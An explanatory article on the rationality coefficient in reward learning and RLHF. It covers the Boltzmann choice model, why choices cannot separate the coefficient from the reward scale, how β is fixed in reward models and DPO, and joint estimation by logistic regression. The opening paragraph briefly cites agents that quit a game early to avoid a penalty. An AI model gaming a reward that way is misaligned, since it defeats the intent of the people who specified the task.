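# Setting and estimating the rationality coefficient in reward learning

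## What the coefficient does and why choices alone do not reveal it

Reward learning is the branch of machine learning that infers what people want from what they do or choose. It produces a reward function, a rule that gives every outcome or course of behaviour a number, higher for better ones. A robot or a language model then learns to score well on that function. Engineers use reward learning because reward functions written by hand often go wrong. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng et al., 2023) mentions agents that quit a game early because quitting avoided a penalty.

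People make mistakes and contradict themselves, so every method of learning reward from their choices needs some assumption about how the two are related. The usual assumption is that people choose better options more often than worse ones, and a single number, the rationality coefficient (β), sets how much more often. Choices depend on β and the reward only through their product, so choices alone cannot determine β. Any method that reports a separate value for β also relies on other data or assumptions.

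The choices are mostly demonstrations or comparisons. In a demonstration, the person carries out the task, and researchers infer a reward that would make the behaviour sensible, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. In a comparison, the person sees two robot trajectories (sequences of states and actions) or two answers from a language model, and picks the better one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually relies on comparisons. Developers fit a reward model to people's picks, then use it to train the system. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that comparisons are practical because people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

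Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that one formula can cover both comparisons and demonstrations. A comparison is a choice between two options, and a demonstration is a choice from all the trajectories the person could have produced, even though nobody lists them. The formula can also cover pushing a robot's arm aside or switching the robot off, once one has worked out what the person could have done instead.

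### The Boltzmann choice model

The formula is the Boltzmann choice model. It makes the probability of choosing an option a proportional to the exponential of β times its reward r(a):

P(a) = exp(β · r(a)) / Σ exp(β · r(b)), where the sum runs over every option b in the set.

When β = 0, the person is equally likely to choose any option, whatever its reward. As β grows, the person becomes more likely to choose the best option, and in the limit always does.

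Two derivations give the formula some support. Kaufmann and colleagues start from a person who perceives each option's value with some random error and picks whichever looks best. If the errors follow a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, the person's choices follow the Boltzmann model. Jeon and colleagues start from a person who settles for "good enough", getting a reward that is on average within some margin ε of the best available. The Boltzmann model is the most random of all the patterns of choice with that average, so it assumes the least beyond the average. A wider margin means a lower β, but the margin is an amount of reward, so its size is meaningless until someone defines the unit of reward.

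With two options, A and B, the formula shrinks to the logistic curve. Write Δ for the reward gap, the reward of A minus the reward of B:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · Δ)).

The person picks A half the time when βΔ is 0, 73% of the time when it is 1, 88% when it is 2, and 95% when it is 3. Researchers working on language models mostly no longer write the coefficient explicitly. Liu and colleagues write the logistic curve without β, which amounts to setting β = 1.

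### One set of choices, many explanations

Suppose a person picks A over B 73% of the time. On the curve, this means βΔ is about 1. Both β and the gap Δ could be 1, or β could be 10 and Δ 0.1, in which case the person is very sensitive to a small difference between the options. Asking the same question a million more times would measure the 73% to several decimal places but would not favor either explanation.

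Adding options does not help either. Say the same person prefers B to a third option, C, 88% of the time.

| β | Gap A − B | Gap B − C | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 73% | 88% | 95% |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 73% | 88% | 95% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 73% | 88% | 95% |

Every row predicts the same behaviour, including on the pair that nobody has asked about yet. The same holds for any number of options, because if we multiply every reward by a positive number c and divide β by c, each exponent becomes (β/c) · (c · r(a)), which equals β · r(a), so no probability changes.

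The table also shows what the choices do settle. In all three rows the second gap is twice the first. Taking the logarithm of the odds between any two options gives

ln(P(a) / P(b)) = β · (r(a) − r(b)),

and these log-odds contain everything that the choice probabilities contain. A quantity is *identified* if the choice probabilities determine it, so that unlimited data would reveal it. The product of β with each reward gap is identified. So are the ratio of one gap to another and, given that β is positive, the order of the options. The value of β is not, and neither is the size of any single gap. Adding a constant to every reward changes nothing either, but that ambiguity leaves the gaps alone and has no bearing on β.

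Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) argue in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that a set of comparisons encodes how often each option beats each other option in a given context, and only some sets of these frequencies fit the logistic form. In the example above, the logistic form requires A to beat C 95% of the time. If the person picked A over C only 80% of the time, no reward would fit, at any β. Choices can therefore show that the model is wrong, but they cannot identify β within it.

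Economists who model how people travel and shop have used the same formula for decades. They generally call the coefficient the scale parameter and, confusingly, use β for the weights a person puts on time, cost and so on. Hess and Rose, in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, observe that "normalising the scale to 1" is not an assumption about people and means only that one can estimate just the product of the scale and the weights. Setting the rationality coefficient β to 1 in RLHF is the same kind of normalisation. Bierlaire, in *Note on the scale parameter*, warns students that a parameter the data do not identify still exists and matters when somebody applies the model in a specific context.

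### Tasks with many steps

A demonstration usually consists of many choices in a row, each affecting what the person can do later. The Boltzmann model then applies to Q(s, a), the total reward the person can expect after taking action a in state s. Whether the proof still holds depends on the assumptions about later steps used to define Q.

If Q assumes perfect play from then on, nothing changes: multiplying every reward by c multiplies Q by c, and dividing β by c cancels it. The other common version assumes that the person earns a bonus for keeping their behaviour random, equal to a weight α times the entropy (the unpredictability) of each choice. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, set out the equations, here with α for their λ. The value of a state is

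V(s) = α · ln Σ exp(Q(s, a) / α),

where Q(s, a) is the immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state, and the person takes action a with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a) / α). In this model 1/α does the work of β. Multiply the rewards by c and also multiply α by c, which divides β by c. If Q and V solved the old equations, then cQ and cV solve the new ones, because the c inside the exponential cancels and the c in front carries through. The equations have only one solution, so cQ and cV are it. The action probabilities depend on cQ divided by cα, and so stay exactly as they were.

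The cancellation requires the entropy bonus to have weight 1/β, but some published versions use a different weight. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) multiplies Q by β when computing the action probabilities but leaves the weight of the entropy bonus inside Q at 1. Suppose that in a two-step task, going left earns a reward of 1 and ends the task, while going right earns nothing and leads to a second choice between two actions that also earn nothing. The person makes that second choice at random, so its entropy is ln 2, or 0.69. With β = 1, going left is worth 1, going right is worth 0.69 because of the entropy bonus, and the person goes left 58% of the time. If the reward is multiplied by 10, β is set to 0.1 and the bonus weight rises to 10, going left is worth 10 and going right 6.9, so the person still goes left 58%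 of the time. If the bonus weight stays at 1 instead, going right is still worth only 0.69, and the person goes left 72% of the time.

With the weight held at 1, demonstrations would in principle reveal β, but only because the model assumes that one unit of entropy is worth one unit of reward to the person. That assumption is a convention about the reward scale, and no observation of the person supports it. Engineers who train robots encounter the same effect. *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains that the scale of the reward does not change the best behaviour in ordinary reinforcement learning, but has to be tuned for each environment when the objective includes an entropy bonus.

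Sequential tasks have a further ambiguity, which is easy to confuse with this one. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that even when β is known, behaviour determines the reward only up to two kinds of change. The first, potential shaping, adds a bonus on entering a state and takes it back on leaving. The second moves reward among the possible results of an action while keeping the average the same. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the shaping result to continuous states and actions. Cao and colleagues show that observing the same person under two discount rates, or in two sufficiently different environments, determines the reward up to a constant, but they assume the entropy weight is known. If it is unknown, the rescaling above cancels in the second environment just as it did in the first, so no number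 of environments observed in this way would reveal β.

### What can separate the two factors

An *anchor* is any added fact or convention that fixes the reward scale. With one in place, β follows from the product.

The most direct way to estimate β is to use a known reward. If an experimenter tells the person which reward to pursue, and A is worth 0.1 more than B under that reward, then picking A 73% of the time means that β is 10. Ghosal and colleagues estimate β this way, from a calibration phase before the real task.

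A researcher can also fix the scale of the reward by convention, either by requiring the vector of reward weights to have length 1 or by tying the scale to a quantity that has its own units. For instance, an example script for the choice-modelling software Biogeme fixes the weight on travel cost at −1, which expresses every other value in money and leaves the scale parameter free to be estimated. The resulting β is meaningful relative to the convention used. Halving the required length of the weight vector doubles the estimate of β, even though the person has not changed.

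A prior, meaning a probability distribution over rewards and coefficients that the researcher sets before seeing any choices, is a softer constraint. All reward-coefficient pairs with the same product make the data equally probable, so Bayes' rule leaves their relative odds as the prior set them. Unlimited data would fix the product but leave β as uncertain as the prior makes it for that product. Kaufmann and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they write that estimating β requires a calibration reward. Ghosal and colleagues point out that one could instead fit β to choices made under an unknown reward by averaging over the possible rewards. This gives an estimate, but its absolute size comes from the spread of rewards the researcher chose for the averaging.

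Finally, when several people share one reward, dividing one person's log-odds by another's cancels the reward and gives the ratio of their coefficients, but not the value of either one.

### When the separate value matters

Suppose either A is better than B by 1 or B is better than A by 1, and both are equally likely beforehand. Under the logistic curve, the log-odds that A is better rise by β when a person with coefficient β answers "A". Each answer's weight is therefore the coefficient of the person who gave it.

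When two annotators (people who compare or rate outputs) disagree, one with β = 2 choosing A and one with β = 0.5 choosing B, the evidence favours A by 1.5 in log-odds, a probability of 82%. A method that gives both the same coefficient treats it as a tie. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes adjusting β as reweighting observations by how faithful one expects them to be. The same arithmetic applies when a robot learns from both demonstrations and comparisons, since a person may handle a clumsy joystick badly and still judge two finished trajectories well. Pooling requires only the ratio between the coefficients, because the reward can absorb any factor common to all of them. However, setting every coefficient to 1 is no longer harmless, because it fixes that ratio at 1.

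The assumed β also affects how certain the learner becomes. After a single answer of "A", a learner that assumes β = 1 is 73% sure that A is better, and one that assumes β = 5 is 99.3% sure. If the person's coefficient is really 1, the second learner is wrong 27% of the time while expecting to be wrong less than 1% of the time. Rescaling the rewards cannot correct for the wrong β here, because the two hypotheses fix the reward gap at 1. Ghosal and colleagues prove more generally that when a person makes a suboptimal choice, the probability the model assigns to that choice under the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises.

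The best next query for a learner also depends on the coefficient. In simulated grid worlds, Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations were the most informative type of feedback when β was high, and that comparisons were more informative when it was low, even when demonstrations and comparisons had the same β. They explain that an erratic demonstrator choosing among all possible trajectories will often land on one that reveals little, whereas the designer of a comparison can leave out uninformative options. In a simulation with β at 0.1 for demonstrations and 10 for comparisons, using the correct values to select queries was particularly important.

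These problems don't arise when the aim is only to rank options and all the choices come from one source with one steady β. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that a wrong coefficient in the Boltzmann model only rescales the learnt reward, which leaves the ordering of all policies (ways of behaving) unchanged. A wrong entropy weight is equally harmless. No other error in the behavioural model is guaranteed to preserve the ordering, and even a slightly wrong discount rate can cause very large errors in the inferred reward.

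In simulations by Ghosal and colleagues with a single type of feedback and a very noisy simulated person, a fitted β gave clearly better rewards than the default of 1. This seems to contradict Skalse and Abate's theorem, but the conditions differ. The theorem assumes that the learner has the person's exact choice probabilities and may pick any reward. The simulated learner had five pieces of feedback and a fixed list of 1,000 candidate rewards, so it could not rely on rescaling the reward to compensate for a wrong coefficient, and with so little data its overconfidence affected the result. The theorem is the better guide for a flexible reward model trained on plentiful comparisons from similar annotators, while the simulations are more relevant to a robot learning from a handful of demonstrations.

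Even in the first case, the arbitrary scale reappears at the next step. As Liu and colleagues describe, RLHF usually trains the language model to maximise the learnt reward minus a penalty, weighted by τ, for drifting away from its starting point. Doubling the reward has the same effect on the best policy as halving τ, so a developer who tunes τ by looking at the results corrects for the scale without estimating β.

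## Fixing the coefficient by hand

The simplest way to set the rationality coefficient, β, is to pick a number. Most work on reward learning does this, either explicitly or by leaving β out of the formula, which sets it to 1. Depending on the reward model, the number can be merely a convention or a strong and possibly false assumption about people, and the published formulas look the same in both cases.

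### Values that researchers have used

Ghosal and colleagues list papers that fix β at a chosen value and papers that leave it out. The earliest on their list with a fixed value is Ramachandran and Amir's 2007 paper on Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, where β is a confidence constant. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) leaves β out. Contractors compared one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games. A neural network predicted a reward for each moment, and the model applied the logistic function to the unscaled difference between the two clips' total rewards.

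They did make one allowance for error, which was to assume a 10% chance that the person answers at random:

P(A over B) = 0.9 / (1 + exp(−Δ)) + 0.05.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" assumes that people answer at random 10% of the time. The paper's reason is that people make mistakes at a constant rate, even when one clip is obviously better, whereas the error rate predicted by the logistic curve falls toward zero as the reward gap grows. The paper does not explain the choice of 10%. With this allowance, the predicted probability of picking the better clip never exceeds 95%, so a single answer can shift the odds between two reward functions by a factor of at most 19. Without it, one mistake on a pair with a reward gap of 10 would count about 22,000 to 1 against the true reward function.

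Unlike β, the random-answer rate can be estimated from people's choices. For example, a person who answers at random 10% of the time might compare three options, where A's reward is 1 higher than B's and B's is 2 higher than C's. This person picks A over B 71% of the time, B over C 84% and A over C 91%. A plain logistic curve that matches the first two figures predicts 93% for the third, and no rescaling of the reward removes the discrepancy. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) estimated the rate by cross-validation in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*.

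Later papers sometimes confuse random answers with wrong ones. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl et al., 2025) describes the 2017 method as switching 10% of the labels. But a random answer is right half the time, so making 10% of answers random produces a 5% error rate on obvious questions, half the rate produced by switching 10% of the labels.

Other researchers have gone to the opposite extreme and treated people as perfectly rational. Jeon and colleagues included β in their general formula but let it go to infinity in most of their experiments, so that one choice rules out every reward under which another option was better. In the exception, a simulated person also chose which type of feedback to give, and the coefficient for that choice ranged from 0 to 10. Metz and colleagues also assumed an infinite β in their baseline experiments and added noise to the simulated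 feedback separately.

Benchmarks with simulated annotators also need a value for β. In *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) built several artificial teachers for robot tasks. One always prefers the clip with more reward, one follows the Boltzmann model with β = 1, and one gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. The Boltzmann teacher judges by the task's own reward, so β = 1 determines how often it errs. It picks the better clip 99% of the time when the two differ by 5 units of reward, but only 62% of the time when they differ by 0.5. Rescaling the task's rewards would therefore change how competent the teacher is.

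Lee and colleagues found that two leading algorithms often did poorly with both the Boltzmann teacher and the one that made mistakes. The algorithms' reward model assumed exactly the rule that the Boltzmann teacher followed, so a wrong coefficient cannot explain the poor results with that teacher; noisy answers are harder to learn from even when β is right.

### Current reward models for language models

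The coefficient is still missing from the standard recipe. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes it: a language model reads the prompt and answer and produces one score at the last token (word fragment), and training minimises

−ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

where σ is the logistic curve. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), from October, presents the same framework as standard. *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025) criticises the formula for being sensitive to noisy data and generalising poorly, but its remedy is to add a margin to the reward gap, and it too starts from a version without β.

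*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the usual formula as a special case of a more general model. One of the conditions is that the noise follows a logistic distribution with scale 1. Since a scale of s corresponds to β = 1/s, this condition sets β = 1, a value the usual formula leaves implicit. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* instead lets β vary between comparisons, and describes a single fixed value as the standard approach.

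### A choice of units or a claim about people

For most of these models, β = 1 is harmless. The scores are unbounded because the last layer of the network can produce any real number, as Nathan Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). The more consistent the annotators are, the further apart training spreads the scores. Setting β to 1 only means that the model measures reward in log-odds.

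If something else limits the size of the reward, fixing β also makes an assumption about how reliably people choose the better option. Suppose a person weighs accuracy at w and brevity at 1 − w, and chooses between two answers, one better by 1 on accuracy and the other better by 1 on brevity. The reward gap is w − (1 − w), or 2w − 1. If w = 0.6 and β = 5, then βΔ = 5 × 0.2 = 1, and the person picks the accurate answer 73% of the time. A learner that assumes β = 1 needs a gap of 1 to explain the 73%, so it estimates that w = 1, which would mean the person does not care about brevity. If the weights did not have to sum to 1, the learner could have fit the same choices with weights of 3 and 2, which have the right ratio.

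Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Coefficients*, faced this problem when personalising language models. Their method combines versions of a model, each trained for one quality, using weights inferred from a user's comparisons. The weights must sum to 1, and the researchers scale every comparison so that the gap between the two answers lies between −1 and 1. They point out that without a temperature (1/β), the log-odds would be confined to the same range, which limits probabilities to between 27% and 73%. A model with β fixed at 1 therefore could not represent a user who picks the better answer nine times in ten. They instead estimate the temperature together with the weights.

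Many reward models lie somewhere in between, because training often penalises large weights. If the reward is linear in its weights w and the loss includes a penalty λ‖w‖², the choice probabilities depend only on u = βw, and the penalty becomes (λ/β²)‖u‖². Raising β from 1 to 10 is then the same as dividing λ by 100, so tuning the penalty in effect tunes β as well.

Christiano and colleagues adjusted the penalty to keep the loss on withheld answers between 1.1 and 1.5 times the loss on the training answers. They also rescaled the learnt rewards to a constant standard deviation before training the agent, which removed any remaining effect of the units. Setting β = 1 therefore assumed almost nothing about the annotators, whereas the 10% random-answer rate was a substantive assumption.

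### The β in direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without first building a separate reward model. Its main setting is the penalty for departing from a reference model, usually the language model before this training. This penalty is also called β, but here it keeps the symbol τ, and β remains the rationality coefficient.

The derivation starts from the usual aim of RLHF, which is to maximise expected reward minus τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's answer probabilities π have moved from the reference probabilities π_ref. The best solution is

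π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / τ) / Z(x),

where x is the prompt, y is the answer, and Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = τ · ln(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + τ · ln Z(x).

Two answers to the same prompt share the last term, so it drops out of the reward gap. If L(y) stands for the logarithm of π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x), then the Boltzmann model becomes

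P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βτ · (L(A) − L(B)))).

The DPO loss depends on the rationality coefficient β and the KL penalty coefficient τ only through their product, βτ. DPO assumes β = 1, so its users can read their setting as the penalty coefficient alone. But a setting of 0.1 is equally consistent with β = 1 and τ = 0.1 and with β = 0.5 and τ = 0.2.

The comparisons do not determine the coefficient in DPO either, because training also adjusts L, the log of the ratio between a response's probability under the trained model and its probability under the reference model. If annotators prefer A to B 73% of the time, the coefficient times L(A) − L(B) must be about 1. With a coefficient of 0.1, the difference has to be 10, and training multiplies the odds of the model producing A rather than B by about 22,000. With a coefficient of 0.5, the difference is 2 and the odds rise about sevenfold.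 Both models fit the annotators' choices equally well but will write very different text. A reward model's scores can be rescaled after training, but changing the coefficient in DPO changes the trained model itself, so developers have to choose it by looking at how the resulting models behave.

Variants of DPO can add more factors to the product. *TGDPO* (2025) multiplies each token's log-ratio by DPO's β and by a factor that depends on a reward for that token. A rationality coefficient would multiply the whole expression, so it could not be estimated separately from DPO's β using the comparisons there either.

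### Choosing a value with a reason

Once the reward scale is fixed, one way to choose β is to decide how much error to expect. Jeon and colleagues prove that for a given set of options, each average shortfall from the best reward corresponds to exactly one β, because a person's average reward rises steadily with β. With two options and a gap of Δ, the expected shortfall ε is Δ times the chance of a wrong choice, which gives

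β = ln(Δ/ε − 1) / Δ.

If two options differ in reward by 1 and we expect the person to lose 0.1 on average by sometimes choosing the worse one, β is ln 9, or about 2.2. If we expect an average loss of 0.5, which is what random choice would produce, β is 0.

The right coefficient depends on the set of options as well as the person. Suppose there are ten options, one worth 1 and the rest worth nothing. A person who loses 0.1 on average still picks the best option 90% of the time, but with nine alternatives this requires β = 4.4. A researcher who converts an error rate from comparisons into a coefficient for demonstrations would need to redo the calculation.

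The β needed to reach a given level of agreement also depends on the mix of questions. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) describes tuning β until about 95% of simulated answers agreed with the reward. If every pair has a reward gap of 1, this requires β = 2.9. If half the pairs have a gap of 0.2 and the other half a gap of 2, it requires a β of about 11, because nearly all the errors fall on the close pairs.

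*Crowd-PrefRL* (2024) used human data as a guide for simulating annotators with β between 0.1 and 10 and up to a 20% chance of an accidental mistake. Their error rates were mostly between 15% and 40%, close to the 12% to 37% that an earlier study had found in people. This is a sensible check on realism, but different values of β can produce the same error rate. An annotator who is wrong 20% of the time on pairs with a gap of 1 might have β = 1.4, or might judge perfectly and press the wrong key one time in five.

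Matching β to an expected error can also fail badly with demonstrations. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) studied a baseline that sets each demonstrator's β from a declared limit on how suboptimal that demonstrator is, then finds the maximum-likelihood reward. They prove that for some datasets, even when a blend of the demonstrators' behaviour is arbitrarily close to optimal, truly optimal behaviour still falls short of the best possible score under the estimated reward by a constant amount. They explain that maximum likelihood tends to give high reward to whatever people do often, including their common mistakes. Their method drops β and keeps every reward under which each demonstrator stays within the declared limit. The proof does not establish how common such datasets are.

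A second way to choose β, held-out likelihood, is to fit the reward with several values of β and pick the value that best predicts answers left out of the fitting. This method fails when the reward scale is free. Suppose a person picks A over B in 73 of 100 training answers and in 70 of 100 held-out answers. The table gives the average log-likelihood of a held-out answer, where numbers closer to zero are better.

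| Assumed β | Gap free | Gap at most 0.5 | Gap known to be 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.613 | −0.651 | −0.651 |
| 1 | −0.613 | −0.624 | −0.624 |
| 2 | −0.613 | −0.613 | −0.613 |
| 10 | −0.613 | −0.613 | −1.507 |

If the gap is free, the fitted value is Δ ≈ 1/β for every β, so the model always predicts 73% and gets the same score. Limiting the gap reveals when β is too low, because the model can no longer reach 73%, but in this example it does not distinguish β = 2 from β = 10. Only knowing the gap identifies β as 2. With a penalised neural network, held-out likelihood may be highest at a particular β, but this could just be because the penalty was too strong or too weak.

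The remaining option is a sweep, which means training with several values of β and comparing the results on another measure, such as the true reward the trained system earns. Ghosal and colleagues did this on a small scale with simulated demonstrators who undervalued later rewards. Lowering the assumed β from 1 to 0.5 brought the results closer to those from a fitted value, and raising it to 5 made them worse. Such sweeps need a known reward for scoring, so they are easy in simulation and much harder with people.

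The measure of performance also needs care, because it can favour overconfidence. When Jeon and colleagues varied the coefficient for the choice of feedback type, the true value did not always give the lowest expected regret (the reward lost by following the inferred reward instead of the true one). They averaged regret over each learner's whole belief, as if the learner picked a reward at random according to its probabilities and acted on it. Take the earlier case where either A or B is better by 1, both are equally likely, and the person's β is 1. After one answer, a learner that assumes the correct β and acts this way is wrong 39% of the time. One that assumes β = 5 is wrong only 27% of the time, because it nearly always follows the answer.

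### The case for erring low

If no good estimate is available, Ghosal and colleagues recommend guessing too low rather than too high. They support this with three propositions:

1. If the person always chooses the best option, the true reward is among the best-fitting rewards, whatever β the learner assumes.
2. The higher the assumed β, the more confident the learner becomes.
3. If the person makes a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises.

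Together, these propositions would mean that a low β does little harm when people are reliable and prevents serious damage when they are not. The third proposition is correct. If the reward of the person's choice is 0.5 below that of the best option, the choice's probability under the true reward is at most 61% when the learner assumes β = 1, and at most 0.7% when it assumes β = 10.

The first proposition is false as stated. Suppose one candidate reward makes A better than B by 0.1, another makes A better by 0.9, and the first is true. A perfectly rational person picks A. That choice has probability σ(0.1β) under the first reward and σ(0.9β) under the second, so the wrong reward fits better for any positive β. The published proof drops the denominator of the Boltzmann formula, which is where the two rewards differ.

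The same example shows that confidence need not rise steadily with β, contrary to what the second proposition implies. Starting from even odds, the learner puts 58% on the second reward if it assumes β = 1 and 61% if it assumes β = 5, but only 50% if it assumes β = 50, because at that value both rewards predict the choice almost perfectly. The proof covers only β = 0 and the limit as β goes to infinity.

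A weaker version of the first proposition holds for comparisons. At any positive β, a correct answer favours every reward that ranks the pair correctly over every reward that ranks it wrongly. But low values also favour rewards under which the choice was easy, which is why the learner in the earlier example inferred that the person cared only about accuracy. Simulations by Ghosal and colleagues are consistent with this. When the default β was too low, the inferred reward was further from the true one than with a fitted β, although the resulting behaviour was about as good. They attribute the difference to constant shifts in the reward, which do not affect behaviour, but a bias towards extreme rewards could also contribute.

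A better argument for erring low does not need the first proposition. In the earlier case, A or B is better by 1 and the person's β is 1. We can measure the learner's loss as the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the truth. Ignoring the answer gives an average loss of 0.69. Assuming the correct β gives 0.58, and assuming 0.2, which is five times too low, gives 0.65. Assuming 5, which is five times too high, gives 1.35, which is worse than ignoring the answer. In this example, underestimating β can at worst raise the average loss to 0.69, whereas overestimating it can raise the loss without limit.

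That waste can still be considerable. If the person's β is really 5, a single answer justifies 99% confidence. A learner that assumes β is 1 needs five answers in a row for the same option to reach that confidence, which is a lot when the robot's owner will answer only a handful of questions.

A low value can also lead the learner to ask for the wrong type of feedback. In the simulation by Ghosal and colleagues where comparisons were far more reliable than demonstrations, a default of 1 for every type made comparisons look much less informative than they were. In another simulation, the default was 10 and the true values were 1 for demonstrations, 0.5 for comparisons and 0.1 for stops. Correcting the default mattered more for interpreting the answers there than in the first simulation. Erring low helps the learner avoid misinterpreting answers, but to choose between types of feedback it also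 needs to know which type is more reliable.

The argument assumes that the learner cannot freely rescale its candidate rewards. This held in the simulations, where every candidate was a vector of length 1. A language-model reward model with unbounded scores can offset a high β by shrinking those scores.

In DPO, lowering β as a precaution against unreliable annotators can backfire. If annotators prefer A 73% of the time, a lower β implies a larger reward gap for the same answers, so training moves the language model further from its reference.

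## Estimating the coefficient and the reward together

Researchers who have no good reason to pick a particular value for β can estimate it from the same choices they use to estimate the reward. The joint maximum-likelihood estimate is the pair of β and reward that makes the observed choices most probable. Because the choice probabilities depend only on the product of β and the reward, many pairs fit equally well, and the researcher must fix the scale of one of them to get a single answer.

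### Anchors in use

Most published anchors limit the weights of a linear reward, r(A) = w · φ(A), where φ(A) lists the features of option A, such as speed or smoothness, and w holds their weights. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026) requires w to have length 1, which fixes the scale. *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (2025) starts from a uniform prior over weight vectors of length 1 or less. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) keeps each weight between −1 and 1 when it learns from noiseless preferences.

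An upper limit on the weights rules out low values of β but not high ones, like the limit on the reward gap in the earlier held-out example, so the remaining values have to be narrowed down another way. A uniform prior over the ball partly does this, because most of a ball's volume lies near its surface. With d features, the average length is d/(d + 1), which is 0.67 for two features and 0.95 for twenty, so with many features this prior is nearly the same as requiring length 1.

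A second kind of anchor fixes the spread of rewards over a reference set of options. The personalisation method of Shen and colleagues scaled every comparison so that the gap lay between −1 and 1. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* applies a variant to simulated annotators, rescaling their reward until the average preference probability over a set of trajectories is 0.9, to make the noise comparable across environments. This rescaling would be useless for estimating β because it sets the annotator's reliability in advance.

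A finite list of candidate rewards also fixes the scale, provided that no two candidates differ only in scale. A prior on the size of the rewards constrains the scale less strictly. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) used a prior standard deviation of 50 for rewards in a simulated moon landing and 1 in a simulated highway, to roughly match the rewards in each task, so a given β would mean very different things in the two.

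Some normalisations set the level of the rewards but not the size of the gaps between them, so they cannot fix β. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the best-fitting reward becomes unique once the reward of one reference action is known. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) covers several other normalisations of this type, such as making the rewards in each state sum to zero. Knowing the rewards of two options with different values would be enough to fix β, because that sets the size of a gap.

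### Comparisons as a logistic regression

With comparisons, a linear reward and weights of length 1, anyone with standard statistical software can compute the joint estimate. Let x be the difference in features between the two options, φ(A) − φ(B). The Boltzmann model becomes

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β w · x)).

Now write u = βw. The probability depends only on u · x, so this is an ordinary logistic regression of the answers on the feature differences, as Liu and colleagues note for the version without β. It has no constant term, since a constant would represent a habit of picking whichever option comes first. The regression returns a vector û, and because w has length 1, there is only one way to split it:

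β̂ = ‖û‖ and ŵ = û / ‖û‖.

The length of the fitted vector is the rationality coefficient β, and its direction gives the reward weights w. Each nonzero vector corresponds to exactly one pair of β and w, so searching over pairs cannot improve on the regression's fit. Kuchelmeister and van de Geer (2023) make the same split for statistical purposes in *Finite sample rates for logistic regression with small noise or few samples*, and remark that the noise level and the length of the weights "should be understood as a single parameter".

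Suppose a robot's trajectories get scores from 0 to 10 for smoothness and for speed. A person compares 100 pairs of trajectories that differ only by one point of smoothness and 100 pairs that differ only by one point of speed. They pick the smoother trajectory 77 times and the faster one 83 times. The entries of the fitted vector are the log-odds of these choices, ln(77/23) = 1.21 for smoothness and ln(83/17) = 1.59 for speed. β is the vector's length, √(1.21² + 1.59²) ≈ 1.99, and dividing the entries by β gives weights of 0.61 for smoothness and 0.80 for speed.

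Other anchors split the same vector differently:

| Anchor | Smoothness weight | Speed weight | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights have length 1 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 1.99 |
| Weights sum to 1 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 2.79 |
| Largest weight is 1 | 0.76 | 1 | 1.59 |
| Smoothness weight is 1 | 1 | 1.31 | 1.21 |
| Best and worst possible trajectories differ by 1 | 0.043 | 0.057 | 27.9 |

All five rows give identical predictions, even though β ranges from 1.2 to 28. For example, if one trajectory is a point better on both features, each row gives a 94% chance that the person picks it. A reader who saw "β = 28" in one paper and "β = 1.2" in another might conclude that the first group was far more reliable, when both numbers could come from the same 200 answers.

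The fitted β also depends on the units of the features. If the speed scores ran from 0 to 20, a one-point difference would become two points and the fitted entry for speed would halve. With weights of length 1, β would then drop from 1.99 to 1.45. A published β is therefore hard to interpret without both its anchor and the units of its features.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) avoids fitting the scale for a different reason. The paper compares how well different models predict the answers of people who had learned a known reward. It considers fitting a scaling factor, which is equivalent to a Boltzmann temperature, but decides against it out of concern that learning only the scale would not represent the real task, in which the reward's other parameters are also unknown.

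### What goes wrong in small samples

The regression estimates β well when there are many answers per feature. With fewer, it tends to overestimate. For example, if βΔ is really 2 for a question, the person picks the better option 88% of the time. If they are asked ten times and pick it nine times, the estimate of βΔ is ln 9, or about 2.2. If they pick it eight times, the estimate is 1.4. There is a 28% chance that they pick it all ten times, and then no finite value fits best, because raising β always makes that result more probable. Including that case, the estimate is too high 66% of the time.

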